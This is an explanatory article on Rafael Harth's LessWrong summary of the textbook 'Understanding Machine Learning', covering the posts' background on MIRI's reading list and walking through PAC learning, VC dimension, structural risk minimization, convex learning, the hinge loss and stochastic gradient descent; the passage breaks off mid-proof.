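# Rafael Harth's LessWrong summary of the textbook "Understanding Machine Learning"

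## The textbook, the MIRI reading list and the plan of the posts

In the winter of 2019–2020, Rafael Harth published fourteen posts on LessWrong that condense a university textbook on the theory of machine learning. LessWrong is a discussion forum whose members have long been interested in artificial intelligence and its risks. A machine learning program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The theory covers when this can succeed, and in particular how many examples are needed to justify trusting the rule on new cases.

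Computer scientists Shai Shalev-Shwartz (Hebrew University of Jerusalem) and Shai Ben-David (University of Waterloo) wrote *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) to give a rigorous but readable account of the field's main concepts and then present the algorithms people use in practice. The book grew out of their lecture courses. Its first three parts are written for first-year graduate students in computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and assume some comfort with probability, linear algebra, analysis and algorithms. MIT still recommends the book to students in its graduate machine-learning course, on a list that also includes a book from 2025.

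The textbook has an introductory chapter followed by 30 chapters in four parts. Part one (chapters 2 to 8) lays the foundations, including PAC learning and the VC dimension, the main tools for working out what a program can learn and from how much data. Part two (9 to 20) covers methods, from linear predictors to neural networks. Part three (21 to 25) extends the theory to other learning problems, such as learning from data without labels, and part four (26 to 31) covers advanced theory for researchers. The book focuses on guarantees for a sample of a given size, unlike much of classical statistics, which often studies what happens as the sample grows without limit. It also assumes less about the distribution that produces the data.

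### Why the book was on MIRI's list

Harth found the book through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Soares's *A Guide to MIRI’s Research* lists reading for students hoping to become MIRI researchers and for professionals in other fields who want to catch up. MIRI announced the guide as the successor to an older course list by Louie Helm and promised regular updates. The guide starts with basics such as set theory, logic and probability, then moves to MIRI's open problems. Soares did not expect readers to complete the whole list, and told them to skip any textbook they disliked.

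In the guide's two-sentence entry on machine learning, Soares recommends Andrew Ng's online course for practical familiarity and, "for a more theoretical introduction", the book by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. Soares gives no further reason, but the guide describes MIRI's work as closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering or practical machine learning, and a book of definitions and proofs suits a reader preparing for that kind of work. The entry seems to be a later addition. The first version of the guide had no machine-learning heading among its basics, and when a reader complained that the list lacked an AI textbook, Soares answered that MIRI's open problems did not require knowledge of current AI methods. In 2016 MIRI took up a second research agenda centred on machine learning, which is probably why the book was added.

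In March 2019 MIRI added a note saying that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015. It recommended its workshops to programmers, who needed no prior familiarity with its research, and newer introductions to everyone else, who could then use the old list to look up particular topics. In a second note, from June 2022, MIRI repeated the warning and named other starting points. When Harth began posting in December 2019, MIRI had been directing newcomers to other starting points for nine months. This doesn't detract from the mathematics, but it means the posts are not a reliable summary of what MIRI then considered essential.

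### What Harth set out to do

Harth had already written up two other textbooks from the guide, *Topology* and *Linear Algebra Done Right*. Soares lists both subjects as useful extra tools that aren't needed to follow MIRI's research. Unlike those two write-ups, the third turned into a self-contained introduction to the field. Harth explains at the start that little of the review was left in it, so the series would be "a sort of shortened version of the book". Harth wrote as a student of the subject who had never used machine learning in practice, according to a comment Harth left under the first post.

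Harth states no other aim. The posts may have been written for people interested in alignment, but the evidence is circumstantial. *Understanding Machine Learning*, the page that collects the sequence, describes its contents in one line as posts on the machine-learning textbook from MIRI's guide. Harth published the posts on LessWrong, and MIRI's 2019 note named LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, as the places to discuss alignment in public. The last post ends by announcing lambda calculus and category theory as the next subjects, and category theory is also in the guide.

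The posts amount to a mathematics course and contain very little about alignment. The closest the first post comes is an aside on whether the small number of examples that learning requires in principle is evidence about "the inference power of a really smart AI". The second post is pure learning theory. The last covers ways of sorting things into more than two categories and then assesses the textbook. The AI Alignment Forum also displays the sequence, but thirteen of the fourteen posts have a score of zero there, and the introduction to neural networks has eight points. Harth was most likely working through a reading list and sharing the notes with a community that knew the list and surely included some people who cared about alignment.

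### The fourteen posts

The series seems to have grown as Harth wrote it. Harth introduced the second post, *Understanding Machine Learning (II)*, as part of a three-part series on the fundamentals, which would have covered only part one of the book. The first three posts came out within six days. From 5 January 2020, Harth posted every Sunday for ten weeks, mostly under the abbreviation "UML". The dates below come from *Machine Learning (ML)*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, and the chapters come from matching each post's subject with the book's table of contents.

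| No. | Title | Date | Textbook chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understanding Machine Learning (I) | 20 December 2019 | 2–3 |
| 2 | Understanding Machine Learning (II) | 22 December 2019 | 4–6 |
| 3 | Understanding Machine Learning (III) | 25 December 2019 | 7, probably 8 |
| 4 | UML IV: Linear Predictors | 8 July 2020 (as listed) | 9 |
| 5 | UML V: Convex Learning Problems | 5 January 2020 | 12 |
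| 6 | UML VI: Stochastic Gradient Descent | 12 January 2020 | 14 |
| 7 | UML VII: Meta-Learning | 19 January 2020 | probably 11 |
| 8 | UML VIII: Linear Predictors (2) | 26 January 2020 | 15 |
| 9 | UML IX: Kernels and Boosting | 2 February 2020 | 16 and 10 |
| 10 | A Simple Introduction to Neural Networks | 9 February 2020 | 20 |
| 11 | UML XI: Nearest Neighbor Schemes | 16 February 2020 | 19 |
| 12 | UML XII: Dimensionality Reduction | 23 February 2020 | 23 |
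| 13 | UML XIII: Online Learning and Clustering | 1 March 2020 | 21 and 22 |
| 14 | UML final | 8 March 2020 | 17; briefly 13, 24, 25 and part four |

The fourth post was almost certainly first published before its listed July date. The next post was already numbered V in January, so Harth probably republished the fourth in the summer. The entries for chapters 8 and 11 are less certain than the rest. Harth assigns all of part one to the first three posts, which leaves chapter 8, on computing time, for the third. No chapter is titled "Meta-Learning", and the closest match is chapter 11, on choosing between models and testing them on data held back from training.

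Harth follows the book's chapter order only roughly. The first six posts take the chapters in ascending order, skipping some. He then goes back to chapter 11, delays boosting (chapter 10) to cover it in the same post as kernels (chapter 16), puts neural networks before nearest neighbours, and leaves multiclass prediction (chapter 17) until the end. The reordering is a minor departure, since Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David themselves suggest a fourteen-week introductory course that teaches chapter 9 before chapters 5 and 6. The compression is more drastic. LessWrong estimates that the fourteen posts take 160 minutes to read in total, while the book is about four hundred pages long.

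### Learning to pick a papaya

Both the book and the posts build their first definitions on the same example. You have just arrived on a small Pacific island where people eat a lot of papayas, a fruit you have never tasted. You want to predict which papayas at the market will be tasty. From experience with other fruit, you decide to judge them by two features: colour, from dark green through orange and red to dark brown, and softness, from rock hard to mushy.

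Harth puts colour and softness on a scale from 0 to 1, so each papaya is a point x in a square, with a label y that is 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. The m papayas you have already tried form the training sequence S = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)). A learning algorithm takes S as input and returns a prediction rule h, which assigns a label to every point in the square, including combinations you have never tried.

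To say anything about papayas you haven't tasted, you need an assumption that links them to the ones you have. The theory assumes that examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which means that a single unchanging probability distribution D produces all of them and each draw is independent of the others. You know nothing about D. The assumption fails if the season changes between your tasting and your shopping, or if the stallholder notices what you like and starts hiding the bad papayas.

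Harth departs slightly from the book's order here. In chapter 2, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David assume that colour and softness completely determine a papaya's taste, so a correct labelling function exists. They drop this assumption in chapter 3. Harth starts with the general case, in which D produces the papaya and its label together. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may then taste different, so even the best possible rule will sometimes be wrong.

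Two numbers measure how good a rule is. The true error is the probability that the rule mislabels a fresh example from D:

L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The training error is the share of the training examples that the rule mislabels:

L_S(h) = (number of i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / m.

If a rule gets 3 of your 40 papayas wrong, its training error is 3/40, or 0.075. You care about the true error, but you cannot compute it, because you do not know D. (Harth writes ℓ and ℓ_S for the two quantities, and calls the second the empirical error.)

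Harth considers this framework very general and gives the example of chess, where x is a position and y is the best move. But Harth concedes that a probability distribution over chess positions is an awkward idea, and someone would also have to supply the best move for each training position. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use chess to illustrate reinforcement learning, which is outside the book's main subject. In their example, the learner sees positions from real games and knows only who won in the end.

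Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing a rule with the lowest training error. Without some restriction it can fail badly, as a calculation in the book shows. Suppose that papayas are spread evenly over a region of area 2, and that the tasty ones are exactly those in an inner square of area 1. One possible rule repeats the known label for any papaya identical to one in the training sequence and answers "not tasty" for everything else. Its training error is zero, so ERM may select it. But the training sequence is finite, so the chance that a new papaya exactly matches one in it is zero. The rule therefore labels practically every new papaya "not tasty" and is wrong about the half that are tasty. Its true error is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. Overfitting is this kind of gap between excellent results on the training data and poor results on new data.

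The standard remedy is to fix a hypothesis class, the set of prediction rules from which the algorithm must choose, before looking at the data. ERM then picks a rule from this set with the lowest training error. For the papayas, the authors propose axis-aligned rectangles, so a papaya counts as tasty if its colour lies within one range and its softness within another. Prior knowledge guides the choice of class, and the authors motivate its use with experiments on animals. Rats that fall ill after eating an unfamiliar food learn to avoid it, but they do not learn to avoid a food when an electric shock follows it. They behave as if they already knew which connections are plausible. Hungry pigeons that received food at fixed intervals, regardless of what they did, came to repeat whatever they happened to be doing when it arrived.

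Restricting the class can exclude the true pattern, as Harth shows with an example. Soft papayas might be disgusting when green but fine when orange. No permitted rectangle can represent this, because each one accepts the same range of softness for every colour it includes. ERM will return the best available rectangle, which beats guessing but misses the pattern however many papayas you taste.

Harth also objects to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's description of an overfitted rule as one that fits the data "too well". He points out that a sensible-looking rule and an absurd one can both have zero training error, so closeness of fit cannot be what separates them. The absurd rule is a bad choice because it was implausible to begin with and the data gave no good reason to adopt it. Harth prefers to treat the problem as one of weighing evidence against prior belief. A single bad papaya in the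 middle of a tasty region is an outlier, but a million of them would change anyone's mind. On this view, a fixed hypothesis class is too crude because it either allows or excludes each rule in advance, and cannot treat a rule as unlikely but possible with enough evidence. The objection is a good one, but it applies to an informal remark that the book introduces with "intuitively", and it doesn't affect the book's definitions or proofs.

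## The first three posts, on what can be learned from examples

Harth argues that overfitting is a matter of how far evidence should move you from your prior beliefs. On this view, you need no prior beliefs only when the evidence covers every case. If you had already tasted every possible kind of papaya, and colour and softness determined the taste, you could memorize the answers. Otherwise, you need prior beliefs to fill the gaps, and a hypothesis class is a simple way to write them down. Harth starts the formal theory with hypothesis classes because they allow an exact definition of successful learning.

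A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if there is a learning algorithm A and a function m(ε, δ) with the following property. For every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, if the training sequence S has at least m(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L_D(A(S)) ≤ L_D(h*) + ε,

where h* is the rule in H with the lowest true error. The gap ε is the "approximately" and the failure probability δ is the "probably". You can't get rid of either. Even if 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, all the ones you happened to try may have been bad. The smallest m(ε, δ) that works is the sample complexity of H.

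The definition only compares A's rule with the best rule in the class. If no rectangle predicts taste well, a PAC guarantee for rectangles only ensures a rule about as poor as the best rectangle. Like the book, Harth splits the true error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of h*, and the estimation error, which is the only part PAC learning limits, is whatever the learner adds to it.

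Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David first define PAC learnability for the realizable case, in which h* has zero true error, and then for the agnostic case, which drops that assumption. Harth gives only the agnostic definition, which is a reasonable shortcut but causes a problem a few paragraphs later.

### 139 examples or 2,900

Harth's first result is that every finite class is PAC learnable by ERM, with a sample complexity of at most ln(|H|/δ)/ε, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. Harth's example has 10,000 rules, a gap of ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). The bound is then ln(1,000,000)/0.1, or about 138.2, so 139 examples should be enough to come within 0.1 of the best rule.

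The formula is correct for the realizable case, where some rule is perfect. ERM then returns a rule with no training mistakes, so it fails only if a bad rule, one with a true error above ε, also makes no training mistakes. A bad rule gets each example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them makes no training mistakes is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives Harth's formula.

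Without a perfect rule the problem is harder. Every rule may make training mistakes, and ERM has to compare error rates that it knows only from a sample. The standard tool here is uniform convergence: with enough examples, the training error of every rule in the class is probably close to its true error, for all the rules at once. Suppose that no rule is off by more than ε/2, and let h_S be the rule that ERM picks. Then

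L_D(h_S) ≤ L_S(h_S) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L_D(h*) + ε.

The middle step holds because no rule in the class has a lower training error than h_S. Harth gives this argument in the second post.

Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value) shows that the chance of being off by more than ε/2 for a single rule is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David add this up over all the rules to get an agnostic bound of 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples. In Harth's example, that is about 2,900, or roughly twenty times 139.

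The book's lower bound shows that 139 examples are too few, which the agnostic bound can't show because it is only an upper limit. At this gap and confidence, any algorithm needs at least about 161 examples. Suppose two rules in the class disagree on one kind of papaya, and either slightly more than 55% of such papayas are tasty or slightly more than 55% are not. Choosing the wrong rule leaves a gap of just over 0.1, and the best you can do is go with the majority of the papayas you have tried. After 139 papayas, the majority will be misleading about 12% of the time, far more than the 1% that Harth's example allows.

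Harth next applies the same formula to a much larger class, every rule that a C program with at most 10,000 bits of compiled code can compute. There are roughly 2^10,000 such programs. For a gap of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.9999, the realizable formula gives about 0.7 million examples, which Harth rounds to "around a million". The agnostic bound gives about 139 million.

The correction doesn't change the central idea that the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. Doubling the permitted length of the programs squares the number of rules but only about doubles the number of examples. The figure of 0.7 million is also still correct if one of the programs is never wrong. But Harth concludes that, given unlimited computing power and i.i.d. data, practically every two-label task is learnable from "a relatively small set of examples", fewer than are often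 available. When no program is perfect, as must usually be the case, the bound supports this conclusion only for someone with over a hundred million labelled examples. The correction also somewhat weakens Harth's aside about how much a very smart AI could infer from little data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make a similar argument using C++ programs of up to 1,000 bits, and they do divide by ε².

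### Why every learner fails somewhere

The second post starts with the question of whether a clever enough algorithm could learn from evidence alone, without prior knowledge. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out. For any learning algorithm and any number of examples m, if the domain has more than 2m points, there is a task on which the algorithm does badly even though a perfect rule exists.

The proof constructs the bad task:

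1. Take 2m points, all equally likely to come up, and consider every possible way to label them with 0 and 1. There are 2^(2m) labelings, and each of them defines a task with a perfect rule.
2. The algorithm sees m examples, so it learns the labels of at most half the points.
3. Pick any point it hasn't seen. The labelings form pairs that agree everywhere except at this point. Both members of a pair produce the same training sequence, so the algorithm makes the same prediction for both and is right for exactly one of them.
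4. Averaged over all labelings, the algorithm is therefore wrong about each unseen point half the time. The unseen points make up at least half of the total, so its average error is at least 1/4.
5. If the average over the labelings is at least 1/4, then for at least one labeling the expected error is at least 1/4.

With b·m points instead of 2m, the expected error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2b). This lower bound is 0.45 for b = 10 and rises toward 1/2, the error of blind guessing, as b grows.

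Harth rightly concludes that you are making an assumption about the world when you expect a papaya to be tasty because similar papayas were. If every labeling were equally likely, you could learn nothing about the other papayas from the ones you had tried. One consequence is that the class of all possible rules on an infinite domain is not PAC learnable.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

The argument above needs only a set of points on which every labeling is possible. A hypothesis class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. (The name comes from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.)

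Harth's example is the class of intervals on a line, where each rule labels the points inside its interval 1 and all others 0. Given two points, an interval can contain both, only the left one, only the right one or neither, which covers all four labelings, so intervals shatter the pair. For three points x < y < z, the labeling (1, 0, 1) is impossible because any interval that contains x and z also contains y. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2.

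The VC dimension of the papaya rectangles is 4. Rectangles can separate four points arranged in a diamond in every possible way. No set of five points allows this, because a rectangle that includes a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point must also include any point left over. The VC dimension matches the number of parameters for both intervals, which have two, and rectangles, which have four, but this doesn't always hold. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of rules built from the sine function that has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

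The fundamental theorem of statistical learning connects all of this. For rules with two labels, Harth lists four equivalent statements about a class H:

1. Uniform convergence holds for H.
2. ERM learns H in the PAC sense.
3. At least one algorithm learns H in the PAC sense.
4. The VC dimension of H is finite.

Harth proves that 1 implies 2 with the chain of inequalities above. 2 implies 3 by definition. To show that 3 implies 4, Harth sketches the no-free-lunch argument. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every m there is a shattered set of 2m points, so no number of examples is enough. Harth omits the hard step, from 4 back to 1, as too technical.

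Harth does describe the main ingredient of that step, but with a mistake. For large m, a class with VC dimension d produces far fewer than 2^m different labelings on m points. Harth says the number of labelings equals the number of subsets of the points that the class shatters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that it is at most that number. The two numbers are equal in Harth's own example, where intervals on three points produce seven of the eight labelings and shatter seven subsets (the empty set, the three single points and the three pairs). But a class that produces only the two labelings 00 and 11 on two points shatters three subsets, the empty set and each single point.

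The slip is harmless because the theorem needs only the upper limit. A class with VC dimension 2 can produce at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 labelings on 100 points, out of about 10^30 possible ones. To prove uniform convergence from this bound, the book replaces the unknown true error with the error on a second, imaginary training sequence of the same length. Then only the labelings of the 2m points in the two sequences matter, and there are few enough of them to reuse the reasoning about finite classes.

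Harth mentions that the theorem has a quantitative version but doesn't state it. Stating it would have exposed the problem in the first post. Up to constant factors, the sample complexity is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, and its upper bound in the realizable case is (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, with ε instead of ε² in the denominator.

### Letting evidence overrule a preference

In the first post, Harth wanted to use several weighted classes instead of one fixed class, so that a learner could initially favour plain rectangles but still choose tilted ones if the evidence supported them. The third post gives the mathematics for this.

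Harth's example is the class of polynomial classifiers on the real line, each of which labels x as 1 when p(x) ≥ 0 for its polynomial p. Polynomials of degree at most n have VC dimension n + 1, so they are PAC learnable for any fixed n. The class of all polynomials has infinite VC dimension, and ERM fails badly on it. If p₁, p₂, … are the training points labeled 1, the polynomial −(x − p₁)²(x − p₂)²… is zero at those points and negative everywhere else, so it makes no training errors but only memorizes the data.

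The class of all polynomials does satisfy a weaker condition called nonuniform learnability, in which the number of examples may depend on the rule you want to compete with, as well as on ε and δ. Competing with a polynomial of degree 50 might take many more examples than competing with the best straight-line rule. You can no longer say beforehand how many examples you need, because you don't know which rule is best.

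A class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a union of countably many PAC learnable classes (countably many means they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Harth proves both directions, one of them better than the book does. Given a nonuniformly learnable class, let H_n contain the rules for which n examples suffice at one particular gap and failure probability. Every rule belongs to some H_n, so it remains to show that each H_n is PAC learnable. The book's proof of this relies on success at a gap of 1/8 and a failure probability of 1/7. Van Erven (2021), in *Errata Relevant to Machine Learning Theory Course for ‘Understanding Machine Learning’*, points out that PAC learnability requires success at every gap and failure probability, and recommends applying the no-free-lunch result directly, with numbers slightly smaller than 1/8 and 1/7.

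Harth applies the guarantee directly, with 1/8 as both the error bound and the failure probability, but one line needs tightening. Harth derives at least a 1/8 chance of an error of 1/7 or more from an expected error of 1/4, but the guarantee just about permits that. The same calculation also gives at least a 1/7 chance of an error above 1/8, which contradicts the guarantee.

For the other direction, Harth introduces structural risk minimization (SRM). You divide the class into subclasses H₁, H₂, … and give each a weight w(n), with the weights adding up to at most 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each subclass, you bound the gap between training error and true error, given m examples and a failure probability of w(n)·δ. SRM uses this bound as a penalty and picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and penalty. A smaller weight lowers the allowed failure probability, which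 makes the penalty larger. For polynomials, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calculate that the number of extra examples you need when you don't know the right degree grows only with the logarithm of that degree.

The guarantee requires the limits for all subclasses to hold at once. Harth calculates the probability that they do by multiplying the individual probabilities 1 − w(n)·δ. This is valid only for independent events, but these events all depend on the same training sequence. If two limits each fail 10% of the time, and never together, both hold 80% of the time, while multiplication gives 81%. The book instead uses the union bound, which limits the chance of at least one failure to at most the sum of the individual chances. That sum is at most δ, so Harth's final figure of 1 − δ is still correct.

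Minimum description length is SRM with one rule per subclass. You write each rule as a string of bits, in a language where no description is the beginning of another, and give a rule of k bits the weight 2^(−k). These weights add up to at most 1. If you toss a coin for each bit and stop as soon as you have spelled out a description, a given k-bit description comes up with probability 2^(−k). With |h| for the length of a rule's description, the bound on its true error is

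L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

Suppose that a 20-bit rule gets 10% of the training examples wrong and a 200-bit rule gets 2% wrong, whatever the number of examples. At 99% confidence, the sums are:

| Training examples | Rule | Training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 bits | 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.212 |
| 1,000 | 200 bits | 0.02 | 0.320 | 0.340 |
| 100,000 | 20 bits | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.111 |
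| 100,000 | 200 bits | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.052 |

The better choice is the short rule with 1,000 examples and the long rule with 100,000, with the switch at about 6,800. Harth found this kind of judgment, "probably not, but maybe with enough evidence", missing from a fixed hypothesis class.

Harth notes the link to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, but leaves out an obvious objection. Description length depends on the language, and the 200-bit rule could take 3 bits in an invented one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David accept this and reply that any language will do as long as you choose it before you see the data. On this account, the bound holds because you chose the language in advance, not because short rules are inherently more likely to be true. It is therefore a weaker defence of simplicity than the name of Occam suggests.

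Harth also mentions consistency, a still weaker notion in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution as well. Harth writes that every countable hypothesis class is consistent and that the memorizing algorithm is a successful learner. The first claim is true, but the second requires a countable domain. In such a domain, a finite number of points carries nearly all the probability, and with enough examples you will have seen them all. In the book's overfitting example, colour and softness are continuous, so the domain is uncountable and memorizing fails however many papayas you taste, even if the hypothesis class contains only the correct rule.

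### What learnability leaves out

None of these results is about running time. ERM over the 10,000-bit programs needs a feasible number of examples, but a direct search would have to check about 10^3,010 programs.

To measure running time, Harth follows the book in using the gap and the failure probability instead of the size of the training sequence, since a learner can simply ignore extra examples. The time limit also applies to the finished rule when it labels a new case. Otherwise a learner could return instantly with a rule that stores the data and does all the work later. (Harth's version of the definition compares the learner's true error with the lowest training error in the class, where the book has the lowest true error. It looks like a slip, as Harth describes the condition as the usual PAC one.)

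ERM is quick for some classes. If the tasty papayas are exactly those inside a rectangle, you can take the smallest rectangle that encloses all the tasty ones you have tried, which requires only the highest and lowest value of each feature. A sample of 240 papayas is enough for a true error of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence, by a bound in one of the book's exercises. Harth warns that ERM usually has no such shortcut, and gives this as the reason the book continues after part one.

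## The later posts, on learning methods, and Harth's verdict on the book

From the fourth post on, Harth discusses how to find a good rule in reasonable time. Posts IV to VI make one continuous argument, starting with a class of rules that is easy to search in some cases and practically impossible to search in others.

### Drawing a line between the papayas

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant and labels the example by the sign of the total. With colour and softness as features, it draws a straight line across the square and labels everything on one side tasty. Harth now writes the labels as 1 and −1, and gives every example an extra feature that always equals 1, so that the constant becomes that feature's weight. The score of an example x is then a·x, the sum of its features times their weights, and the predicted label is right when y(a·x) is positive,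 where y is the true label.

The Perceptron algorithm finds a line that separates the tasty papayas from the rest, if one exists. It starts with the weight vector a at zero, replaces a with a + yx whenever an example (x, y) is on the wrong side, and stops when no such example is left.

Suppose you judge by softness alone and have tried two papayas, a mushy one that was tasty and a rock-hard one that wasn't. With the extra feature, they are (1, 1) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1. The weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1), (2, 0) and finally (2, −1), which labels both correctly. The resulting rule is that a papaya is tasty if its softness is above 1/2. (Harth counts an example as wrong only if its score has the wrong sign. Since every score starts at zero, the algorithm would then stop immediately. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count a score of zero as a mistake.)

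Harth sketches why the algorithm stops. Let a* be weights with y(a*·x) ≥ 1 for every example, and let R be the length of the longest example. Each correction raises a·a* by at least 1. It also raises ‖a‖², the squared length of a, by at most R², because the example was on the wrong side. After t corrections, a·a* is at least t and ‖a‖ is at most R√t. But a·a* can't exceed ‖a‖‖a*‖, so t is at most R²‖a*‖². In the softness example this limit is 2 × 5 = 10, and the algorithm needed five corrections.

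Harth's other method is linear programming. Each example imposes one linear constraint on the weights, y(a·x) ≥ 1, and free software can find weights that satisfy all the constraints.

Both methods fail if no line separates the data, because the Perceptron never stops correcting and the constraints have no solution. Finding the line with the fewest training mistakes is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case when there are many features. Harth suggests that separable data may not be so rare when there are very many features, as in text classification with one feature for each of about 171,000 English words. With only two features, a few atypical papayas can make the data inseparable.

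### A convex problem that no one can learn

The number of training mistakes is hard to minimize because it changes in jumps. If you move the line slightly, usually nothing happens, so you don't know which way to go. Convex functions don't have this problem. A function f is convex if its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them:

f(u + α(v − u)) ≤ f(u) + α(f(v) − f(u)), for all α between 0 and 1.

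Any local minimum of such a function is a global one. If f were lower at some distant point v than at u, it would start falling as soon as you moved from u toward v, so u could not be a local minimum.

The rules must also form a convex set, which is a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Harth says the book's definition doesn't require the set to be in a vector space, and that otherwise there might be no line segments. But the definition in the authors' online copy begins "A set C in a vector space". That copy differs slightly from the printed edition, so Harth may have read a version without those words.

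Convexity makes a problem easier to search, but it doesn't guarantee that the problem is learnable. Harth shows this with an example from the book in which the task is to predict a number. The rules have the form x ↦ αx, with α between −1 and 1, and the loss (the penalty for a prediction) is the squared error (αx − y)². Both the set of rules and the loss are convex. Now take a tiny number μ, say 0.001, and consider two possible sources of data:

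- Source A always produces x = 1 with y = −1.
- Source B produces the same example 99.9% of the time, and x = 1,000 with y = 0 the remaining 0.1%. (In general, the rare example has x = 1/μ and probability μ.)

After 100 examples from source B, there is a 90% chance that you have seen only the common example. In that case, you can't tell which source you have, and any α you choose is bad for one of them.

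If you choose an α of −0.5 or lower, the data may come from source B. Your prediction at x = 1,000 is then −500 or lower, but the correct answer is 0, so your squared error is at least 250,000. Since x = 1,000 occurs once in a thousand examples, your expected squared error is at least 250. The rule α = 0 has an expected squared error of 0.999 on source B, and the best rule does only slightly better. If you choose an α above −0.5, the data may come from source A. Your expected squared error is then above 0.25 if α is below 0, and at least 1 otherwise, while α = −1 makes no error on source A.

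More examples don't help, because PAC learnability requires a number of examples that works for every distribution. If a learner has a million examples, you can set μ to one in a hundred million. The rare example then has less than a 1% chance of appearing in the training sequence, and the lower limit for source B, 1/(4μ), rises to 25 million. This doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem, which covers rules with two labels, where the loss on an example is at most 1, while squared error has no upper limit.

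The remedy is to limit how steep the loss can be. A function is ρ-Lipschitz if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ ρ‖u − v‖ for all u and v. Suppose the loss on every example is ρ-Lipschitz in the weights, and every permitted weight vector has length at most B. Then the losses of two rules on the same example differ by at most 2Bρ, so an example with probability μ adds at most 2Bρμ to the gap between their expected losses, which is small if the example is very rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call these problems convex-Lipschitz-bounded and prove that they are all learnable. They prove the same when the loss is instead nonnegative and β-smooth, which means its slope is β-Lipschitz.

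Harth correctly concludes that the two-point example lies outside both families, but the explanation contains a small mistake. The derivative of the loss with respect to α is 2x(αx − y). Harth omits the factor x and attributes the large slope to large values of α, but α never exceeds 1. The slope is large because x is large. It reaches 2 million at x = 1,000, and since x has no upper limit, no single ρ works for every example.

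### The hinge loss

To apply this result to papayas, you need a convex loss with limited slope instead of a count of mistakes. Harth uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(a·x)), where a·x is the example's score. The loss is 0 for an example on the correct side with a score of magnitude 1 or more, 0.5 for one on the correct side with magnitude 0.5, and 3 for one on the wrong side with magnitude 2. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is at least the share of mistakes. This makes it a surrogate loss, which you minimize in place of the loss you care about. The hinge loss is also convex, and its slope is at most the length of x. If you limit the lengths of the examples and the weights, the problem is convex-Lipschitz-bounded.

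The hinge loss penalizes a big mistake more than a narrow one, unlike a simple count of mistakes. Harth finds this reasonable and argues in the fourth post that a classifier with ten confident mistakes may be worse than one with eleven narrow ones, because the second may have been less lucky in close cases.

But minimizing the surrogate can also produce a very bad predictor. Suppose you have one feature and no constant, 90% of examples have x = 1 and label 1, and the other 10% have x = 20 and label −1. Any positive weight mislabels only the 10%. But an error at x = 20 adds so much hinge loss that the average is lowest, at 0.945, with a weight of −0.05. That weight gets the 10% right and mislabels all the others, so the true error is 0.9 when it could have been 0.1.

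Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include this risk in their bound. The true error of the learned rule is at most the lowest true error in the class, plus the estimation error, plus the difference between the lowest hinge loss and the lowest true error. In this example, that difference is 0.845. Harth is right that the method performs well when the two losses are close, but nothing in the method makes them close. The original problem is still NP-hard, and minimizing the hinge loss is an easier problem that may have a different answer.

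### One example at a time

The sixth post is about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Harth calls "the big Machine Learning technique". The gradient of a function is the vector of its partial derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase, so you can minimize a function by repeatedly taking a small step the other way. You can't do this directly with the expected loss, because you don't know the distribution of the data. Instead, each step of SGD takes the gradient g of the loss on a single fresh training example and updates the weights a to a − ηg, where η is the step size. Since the examples are i.i.d., on average g equals the gradient of the expected loss, so each step is in the right direction plus some noise.

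With the hinge loss, the update leaves the weights a unchanged if y(a·x) is at least 1 and otherwise changes them to a + ηyx. This is the Perceptron's correction scaled by the step size η, except that it also applies to correctly classified examples where y(a·x) is below 1. The algorithm returns the average of all its weight vectors after a single pass through the data, so it always finishes, even when no line separates the papayas.

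For convex-Lipschitz-bounded problems, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that B²ρ²/ε² steps are enough to bring the expected loss within ε of the best in the class. Let a* be the best permitted weights, and let a_t and g_t be the weights and the gradient at step t:

1. A convex function lies above its tangents, so on the current example the loss of a_t exceeds the loss of a* by at most g_t·(a_t − a*).
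2. By the update rule, the squared distance to a* changes by −2η g_t·(a_t − a*) + η²‖g_t‖². A step at which you are doing much worse than a* therefore tends to bring you closer to it.
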